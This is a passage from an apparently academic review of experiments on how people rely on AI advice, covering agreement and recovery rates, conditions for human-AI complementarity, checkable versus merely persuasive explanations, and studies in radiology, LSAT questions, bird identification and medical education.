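*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out this accounting for yes/no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more than two options, the person also has to find the right answer.

The low-confidence questions from Xu and colleagues illustrate the identity. The AI answered 46 of the 122 correctly, so p is 0.377.

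| | AI right (agreement rate) | AI wrong (recovery rate) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Raters who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

For the unaided raters, the middle columns give the shares they got right without seeing the AI's answers. With help, joint accuracy is 0.377 × 60.9 + 0.623 × 24.6, or 38.3 percent. Of the roughly 10-point gain, 6.6 points came from questions the AI had right and 3.3 from questions it had wrong, though the 3.3-point improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.21). By the same identity, the raters only drew level with the AI because the 14.7 points they lost by not giving its right answers nearly offset the 15.3 they gained by correcting its wrong ones.

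Suppose a person cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the AI at the same rate, A, whether it is right or wrong. On yes/no questions, her agreement rate is A and her recovery rate is 1 − A. If the AI is 70 percent accurate and she follows it 70 percent of the time, joint accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent, which is lower than the 70 percent she would get by always following it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, on average, such a person never beats an AI that is better than chance, however often she follows it. An explanation that changes only how often people follow the AI therefore cannot produce complementarity.

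Even a discerning person can correctly override an accurate AI only occasionally. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 decisions, at most 10 overrides can be correct, and any others replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who overrides it more than 20 times will be less accurate than the AI alone, even after correcting all 10 of its errors.

The two rates also show differences that joint accuracy hides. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations for an AI that is 70 percent accurate, each of which raises joint accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. With the first, people reject every wrong answer but also more than half of the right ones. With the second, they accept all the wrong answers and most of the right ones. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked equally well, although only the first helped people catch errors.

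### Formal conditions for complementarity

Campagner and colleagues work out what has to happen for a team to beat both of its members. They assume a question with two possible answers, a first judgement that the person makes before seeing the AI's, and a way of establishing the truth later. Suppose also that whenever the person and the AI agree at first, the person keeps the shared answer. Then the team achieves complementarity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

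- Human correction: when the person sticks with her own answer against the AI's, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- Algorithmic correction: when the person gives up her own answer for the AI's, her own was wrong more often than right.

As before, the proof counts corrected and spoiled answers, but only where the person and the AI disagree, because the answers they share stay fixed. The dermatologist in the earlier example overruled the AI 12 times, correcting 5 answers and spoiling 7, so she finished at 74, 2 below the AI's 76. She accepted the AI's answer in the other 36 disagreements. It was right in 21 of them and wrong in 15, so she finished 6 above her own score of 68. When the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone determines whether the team beats both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

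If people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, they can be more accurate than the AI only when their gains from correcting it exceed any net loss from abandoning shared answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, doctors overruled the AI correctly 45 times and wrongly 9 times, a net gain of 36 right decisions. They also abandoned a right shared answer 16 times and a wrong one 10 times, a net loss of 6. They therefore made 30 more right decisions than the AI, out of 288.

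The table gives the results of all seven studies. The last two columns count the disagreements in which the doctor kept her own answer.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept own answer, AI wrong | Kept own answer, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
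| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three studies, where the doctors were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the doctors failed to correct it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes doctors less willing to correct it.

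Their own counts suggest a different explanation, that doctors lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In the four failures, doctors who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice about 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they rarely gave in to the AI. In the knee study, doctors who were wrong at first received correct advice 284 times and kept their own answer in 238 of those cases. A more accurate AI also makes it harder for humans to improve on its answers, simply because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject.

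The conditions help diagnose a result, but they nearly restate it. A doctor who knows that she must overrule the AI correctly more often than mistakenly still does not know which advice to overrule. No one can check the conditions in a workplace where the AI's advice appears together with the case, because people there make no separate first judgement. Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity can be known only after the outcomes are in, and that the usual definition ignores both its size and the time and other resources it takes. A team that makes one fewer mistake than the AI meets the definition as fully as a team that makes twenty fewer, however much longer each decision takes.

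## When an explanation helps the person check the answer

A person with the final say improves on the AI by overruling it when it is wrong, so she needs a way to tell which answers are wrong. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2022) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets her check whether the answer is correct. If checking takes as much effort as solving the problem from scratch, the explanation saves her no effort, and she will either solve the problem herself or accept the answer without checking it.

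### Checking an answer and working it out

Their main example is a maze. The AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose solving a maze takes her four minutes, following a drawn path takes twenty seconds, and the AI draws a valid path for 80 of 100 mazes. She can check all 100 paths in about 33 minutes and then spend 80 minutes solving the 20 mazes where the path failed. Solving all 100 herself would take more than six and a half hours. Checking is also faster than solving for the many problems called NP-complete, because anyone can quickly check a proposed solution but nobody has a fast general method of finding one.

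With a perfect check, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time at sorting images into 1,000 categories, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is 80 percent accurate alone, accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise relies on her own. Her agreement rate is 100 percent and her recovery rate is 80 percent, so joint accuracy is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80, or 82 percent. Blake, who is 50 percent accurate alone, reaches 55 percent. Both beat themselves and the AI. (The sum assumes that they are as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on everything else. In practice people tend to do worse there, as Jain and colleagues found with fact-checking.)

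The maze also shows that an explanation can let the person confirm one answer but not the other. A valid path proves that the answer is "yes", but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it is "no", because another path may exist. A small change to the question can remove the check. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits and draws a path to one of them, the person still has to find paths to the other two exits to compare the distances.

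Most explanations in experiments help the reader check the answer far less than a drawn path does. Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlighted words, for example, seldom reveal a mistake. The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the reader doesn't notice the error. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even when she is right to be suspicious, she has to solve the problem herself and has saved no time.

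An explanation's format matters less than what the reader can conclude from it. When a question has a factual answer and the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states it, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. For some tasks, no format lets the reader check the answer. For example, nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend next year, because the outcome partly depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can see.

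Fok and Weld also conclude that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A proof that a mathematician wrote after guessing the result is still a proof. Much of explainable AI research, by contrast, has tried to make explanations faithful to the model. Their argument seems right for a single decision, although someone who uses the same AI for months may learn more about its weaknesses from faithful explanations.

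As evidence for their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They credit explanations with making the team more accurate than either the person or the AI alone in five: trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In three others, two of them from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, teams also beat both the person and the AI, but they did so without explanations too. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow checking after the results were known, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable once you know that it worked. A stronger test would deliberately vary how much effort it takes to check the answer.

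### What makes checking worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and she weighs the effort of each against the benefit of being right. Earlier experiments often used explanations that took as much work to check as the task itself. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal, for example, gains little from a list of estimates for each ingredient, because she has to check every one. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow, and the reward for a right answer is large.

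Their participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the suggested exit, and another 170 also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Half of each group worked on small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, and the other half worked on large ones (50 by 50).

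Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on either size, but on large mazes it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose as well. Based on their theory, Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too.

Four further experiments varied other factors that could affect whether checking was worth the effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") are harder to check than a highlighted path because the reader has to trace them on the maze. A highlighted path is easier to check if it changes colour where it crosses a wall. Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to follow, and it also fell when participants earned a larger bonus for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations when the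 maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

These results are good evidence that people will check an answer if checking is easy and worthwhile. They are weaker evidence about real AI systems, because the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall, a mistake anyone could find by following the path to the end. A real AI can give a wrong answer with a reason that contains no visible fault.

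Feature-based explanations, which show what influenced the AI, produced the opposite pattern. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that these explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two findings are compatible. A person can follow a path through a large maze without being good at solving mazes, so the check stays easy as the task gets harder. But to judge whether the AI gave weight to the right features, a person has to know which features matter, and on a hard decision she doesn't. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on how much harder the task is than the check.

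### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a task where written reasons are awkward to check with one where they are easier to check. The first two of their three experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks which of eight panels completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers paid participants, who were university students in science and engineering, for each correct answer.

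In the first experiment, 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles in three stages. They gave their own answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, or a heat map from a smaller network trained on such puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
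|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students' accuracy rose by almost 13 points when they saw the AI's answer, with little change in their confidence. The explanation then made them more confident but only about as accurate as before. It also didn't help when the AI was wrong, which is when students most needed help. In the 206 trials that Cohen and colleagues analysed by whether the AI was right, students scored 33.7 percent on the AI's mistakes both before and after the explanation. When the AI was correct, their score went from 64.8 to 62.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

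By the third stage, the students had already committed themselves twice, which could have made them reluctant to change their minds again. The second experiment avoids this problem by showing everything at once. Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 students to five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI scored 24.6 percent. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with written reasons, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option. These groups scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences between them.

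Written reasons came with the lowest recovery rate in that experiment, 16.2 percent, and probabilities with the highest, 37.5 percent. That difference narrowly missed significance across the groups (p = 0.055). It is also hard to interpret, because the groups saw different puzzles and, in some cases, answers from different AIs. (Had a simple rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points clear of the next, and kept the student's answer otherwise, the probability group would have scored 69.5 percent instead of 60.5.)

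Written reasons did much better on the LSAT questions. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions each. The AI answers came from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
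| Answer and expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's accuracy at 60 percent, the identity from the previous section gives a joint accuracy of 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5, or 72.5 percent, for students who saw the AI's reasons, and 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5, or 48.5 percent, for students who saw only the answer. Of the 24-point difference, 16 points come from adopting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Both rates rose, as one would expect if the reasons helped students check the answers. If the reasons had only made the AI more convincing, students would have adopted more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. Students who saw the reasons still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

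Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit the LSAT because its questions are also in words. A student can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to match a sentence about shapes to the picture first. The prompt may also matter, because it asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, which lets a reader compare them even if the AI's choice is wrong. The experiments don't separate these possibilities, because the two tasks also differed in the AI, the quality of its reasons and how useful its probabilities were. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

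The LSAT result is promising but tentative. Each group had 20 students, and the researchers did not calculate beforehand how many they would need. The recovery rates also depend on just four questions, and a different four could have produced different rates. Each group had 80 chances to correct the AI. Students who saw the AI's reasons corrected it 38 times, and students who saw only its answer corrected it 22 times.

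There was also no group without AI, so nobody can confirm complementarity, although students who saw the AI's reasons scored 72.5 percent, above the AI's 60. It would be surprising if students working alone scored higher than 72.5 percent, since others who saw the AI's answers scored 48.5. A more serious problem is that the recovery rate of 27.5 percent may reflect hard questions as much as misleading answers.

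Finally, the paper reports identical test results for the differences in recovery and in accuracy (H = 22.30, effect size 0.254). Two different sets of scores would almost never produce identical results, so one is probably a copying error. Comparisons between pairs of groups provide separate evidence for the accuracy result, but there is no such evidence for the recovery result, which matters more for the question of checking. In the revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues claim only that support should fit the task, and they call the work an early foundation.

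### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written reasons on specialists in a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each from a medical journal's picture quiz. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. One group of 24 saw a short answer with little or no reasoning. Another group of 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a brief comment on each. The remaining 23 saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

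| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases separately according to whether the explanation itself was correct.)

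Only step-by-step reasoning gave a significant gain over working without AI. It also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors recognise and override the AI's errors.

Their own figures support that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting mistakes than those who saw a short answer. They followed about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses, compared with between 25 and 31 percent for the short-answer group. But they adopted more right diagnoses, partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step. Multiplying the AI's accuracy by the agreement rate shows that radiologists adopted a right diagnosis in at least 72.6 percent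 of cases with step-by-step reasoning and at most 67.6 percent with a short answer. So at least 5 of the 7.2 points came from following good advice.

The researchers tried to correct for the difference in the AI's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (p = 0.016). The second analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three forms. There the radiologists scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list and 89.6 percent with the short answer, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference. But it holds the AI's accuracy constant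 more directly than the statistical model does, and it gives little support to the idea that the reasoning itself helped.

Doctors who saw the list of differential diagnoses followed the AI's first choice in most of the cases where it was wrong, even though they use such lists all the time and the alternatives should have made them reconsider. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so none of the three forms of explanation produced complementarity.

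### Matching parts of images

In an earlier experiment, explanations did help people reject wrong answers on a subject most of them knew little about. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked online participants whether an AI had correctly named a bird's species. Some saw only the AI's label and its confidence. Others also saw five photographs of the species that the AI had chosen, with boxes linking parts of the bird to matching parts of the birds in the photographs. Participants who had never heard of the species could still check the AI's answer by comparing features such as the beaks.

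The AI was wrong on half of the images by design. Participants who saw explanations from the more successful of two matching methods rejected 53.5 percent of wrong labels, while those who saw no explanation rejected 41.2 percent. The first group accepted slightly fewer right labels, 86.0 percent against 89.9 percent, but their overall accuracy was higher, at 69.7 percent against 65.5 percent. Participants who saw similar photographs without any matching of parts rejected only 33.2 percent of wrong labels. Those photographs looked like the bird as a whole whether or not the label was right, so they seemed to confirm even wrong labels.

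These gains depend on how often the AI is wrong. On an ordinary set of bird photographs, the AI would be right about 85 percent of the time. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the experiment, they would score about 81 percent with the explanation and 83 percent without it. Both scores are lower than the AI's own because people would lose more by rejecting right labels than they would gain by rejecting wrong ones. Participants also only had to say that a label was wrong, which is easier than naming the right species.

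On photographs of familiar objects and animals, the explanations did not help. People who saw no explanation scored highest, at 81.6 percent, while those shown matched parts scored 77 to 79 percent. Part of that gap may come from the images, since each group saw different ones. But the cost-benefit account would also predict this result, because someone who can recognise a toaster can check the label without seeing five other toasters.

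*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* also found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based ones led to better decisions and helped people achieve complementarity. Examples give people something to compare with the case in front of them, so they can use what they already know.

### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can only help people who read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found by accident that many participants did not. Working online, they predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To find out who was paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong option.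 Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues at first took this to mean the participants were not trying, but people who decided quickly were about as accurate as people who took their time, and accuracy rose from 65.5 percent on first choices to 72.3 percent on final ones. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with every participant who saw it, so the 87 percent probably overstates how often people skip explanations in general. Still, participants spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8 percent of all cases.

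Participants read more when the AI disagreed with their first choice, and took only about half as long to make their final choice when it agreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, since an explanation for something you already believe is unlikely to change your decision. But it means explanations offer little protection when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nothing prompts the person to read the explanation closely.

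Spending longer on an explanation did not guarantee a better check. Participants who saw an explanation in full sentences took about four times as long to make their final choice as those who saw none. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read these texts switched to the AI's answer almost as often when they had been right and the AI was wrong (73.3 percent of cases) as when they had been wrong and the AI was right (76.7 percent). These subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues present the figures as exploratory. The texts described which facts about a student had influenced the AI, and readers seem to have found that persuasive whether or not the prediction was correct.

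## When an explanation persuades without informing

An AI can usually give a reason for a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a book review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. The AI wrongly classes the review as positive and highlights the opening sentence as its reason. A reader who stops there will find the reason convincing, because the praise is in the text, so she becomes more confident in the AI's answer and accepts it. The same happens when the AI is right, so she accepts more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones.

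An explanation is informative only if it convinces the reader more often when the AI's answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and its explanations convince her 90 percent of the time whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer with a convincing explanation is still 80 percent likely to be right, so she has learned nothing about whether this answer is right. If the explanations still convinced her for 90 percent of right answers but for only 30 percent of wrong ones, an answer with a convincing explanation would be 92 percent likely to be right.

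Reasons that persuade without informing can still raise joint accuracy. On yes/no questions, the change is:

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

If an AI is 80 percent accurate and its explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 5 points, joint accuracy rises by 3 points, even though overreliance has increased. The right answers add 4 points and the wrong ones subtract 1. The gain disappears only when acceptance rises four times as much on wrong answers as on right ones.

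### Why the early successes did not show complementarity

By 2021, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately with an AI that explained itself. Bansal and colleagues collected eight such results. In all seven that reported full scores, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. Four of them measured the share of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanation |
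|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In the first study, people working alone did barely better than chance, so copying the AI more often was enough to raise their score. Their improvement is therefore not evidence that they used the explanations to find the AI's mistakes.

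They also had little chance of beating the AI. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the AI is so much better than people, they may make all of its mistakes and others too.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people an AI about as accurate as they were. Crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative, or answered four-option logic questions from the LSAT. The researchers measured unaided accuracy in a pilot, then chose items so that the AI's accuracy would be similar.

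| Task | Items | People alone (pilot) | AI alone | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

On each task, one group worked without AI and another saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation in one of three forms. The first supported only the AI's answer, the second also supported the runner-up, and the third, which the researchers called adaptive, also supported the runner-up but only when the AI's confidence was low.

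The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words. Software estimated which words had most influenced the AI, and for one group a researcher picked the phrases by hand. At the time, no automatic method could write usable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers. The book had none for the wrong options, so the researcher wrote a supporting argument for each, matched in tone and length. A participant who received a wrong LSAT answer therefore also received an argument that the researcher had written to support it.

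Each condition had about 100 participants. On the review tasks, they learned after every item whether they had been right, and they could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90 percent. The AI scored 84 percent, so copying all its answers would not earn the bonus.

On every task, every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews in the main experiment, people alone scored 82 percent, the AI scored 84, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89. People who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer scored 88 (p = 0.24 for the difference). Seeing the answer and confidence raised accuracy above the unaided level by a relative 2.2 percent on the book reviews and 20.1 percent on the LSAT. Adding explanations did not significantly increase accuracy further on any task.

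Splitting the results by whether the AI was right suggests why. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84 percent of the time, a one-point gain on its right answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones, so overall accuracy can stay almost unchanged even when people catch noticeably fewer of the AI's errors.

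Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". This is best treated as a tendency, because the evidence for wrong recommendations comes from eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions, and the paper reports no significance test for the results split by whether the AI was right. On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI fail on obvious cases and learned to rely on it less, so convincing highlights swayed them less.

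The adaptive explanations added an argument for the other answer on the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident. That half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so the argument appeared where people most needed it. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Participants' accounts suggest that few of them used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of the 138 who mentioned using an explanation, 17 said they used it this way, and 29 said it helped them skim the text.

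This is a demanding test because the comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer. The experiment cannot rule out that explanations would have helped people who otherwise saw only the answer.

### Making the reasons more persuasive

The highlights in 2021 were crude, but language models can now argue fluently for almost any answer. If persuasion is the problem, more persuasive writing should make it worse. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether someone in an American census earned above a certain income or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o made the same predictions and was right about 70 percent of the time.

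On each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw reasons, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons appeared word by word, partly to stop people from skipping them. Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive reasons would increase reliance, reduce accuracy, and worsen calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence follows their accuracy. Most of these effects did not appear. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the style of the reasons did not substantially affect calibration.

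Reliance rose significantly only when neutral reasons were compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase for the persuasive style was not significant, and the extreme style produced no clear increase. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. A calm explanation may be harder to resist than an obvious attempt to persuade, although the experiment did not establish that directly.

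Marusich and colleagues separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones to find out why higher reliance had not made people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. When people also saw reasons, they followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right predictions. One would expect this pattern if the reasons persuaded people without informing them, but the researchers had not planned this analysis and present it as exploratory.

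The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, a 5-point rise in reliance on both its right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss. The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether anyone achieved complementarity.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied this question in a real screening task in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health challenge at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. They worked without AI, with the AI's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were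 experts and 156 were non-expert community volunteers.

Lane and colleagues found that written reasons increased reliance on the AI across 3,002 decisions. They call this an oversight paradox because people often expect explanations to strengthen human control. They also found signs that the reasons may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. In an earlier account of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues report that the AI's reasons influenced the subjective judgements of both experts and non-experts.

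The experiment is good evidence that reasons change what evaluators do. It is less clear that they cause overreliance, because agreeing with the AI more often is a mistake only where its recommendation is wrong, and the merit of an early-stage proposal may take years to become clear. The possible loss of unconventional proposals matters because rejected projects seldom go ahead, so evaluators seldom find out that they rejected a good one.

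### The effect of advice without reasons

People also accept bad advice that comes with no argument. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They could decline to answer any question, and some could also ask a language model instructed to reply briefly.

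The researchers chose questions that the model would almost always get wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to a bad answer when "I don't know" is still an option, not how useful AI advice is in general.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI replies, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When nobody earned money for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 percent right. Average confidence, which only one of the experiments measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. As well as filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have gotten right.

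Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. When consulting the AI was optional, these participants did so less often. In the last experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, the incentives raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent among people who saw the advice, while accuracy stayed at 27 percent among those who did not. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result.) Even with money at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer only 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who did not see it.

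Marcoccia and colleagues had no group that saw reasons, so we can't tell from their experiments whether reasons would have made matters worse. But they found that an answer without reasons can raise confidence and lower accuracy, effects that people often blame on explanations. They also found a harm that most other experiments cannot detect. Participants in the studies by Bansal and by Marusich had to choose an answer every time, so they could not say they didn't know. A doctor who recognises that she doesn't know can order another test or ask a colleague, but she may not do so if an AI's answer has made her feel that she knows.

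This matters for interpreting a medical trial with a striking result. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training to three groups of 37. All of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group had no AI help, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw misleading explanations that the researchers had designed to be plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the main figures:

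| | No AI | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Confidence (1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Both raised confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

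Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but the comparison is puzzling. In the misleading group, 70 percent of the wrong answers matched the promoted option, so students chose that option on about 64 percent of all questions. If correct explanations had drawn students to the right option anywhere near as strongly, that group would have scored far above 23 percent. The correct explanations may have covered the relevant medicine without pointing as plainly to one option. An error is also possible, since Solan notes that the journal released the manuscript before editing it. Either way, the result doesn't show that students find false reasons more convincing than true ones.

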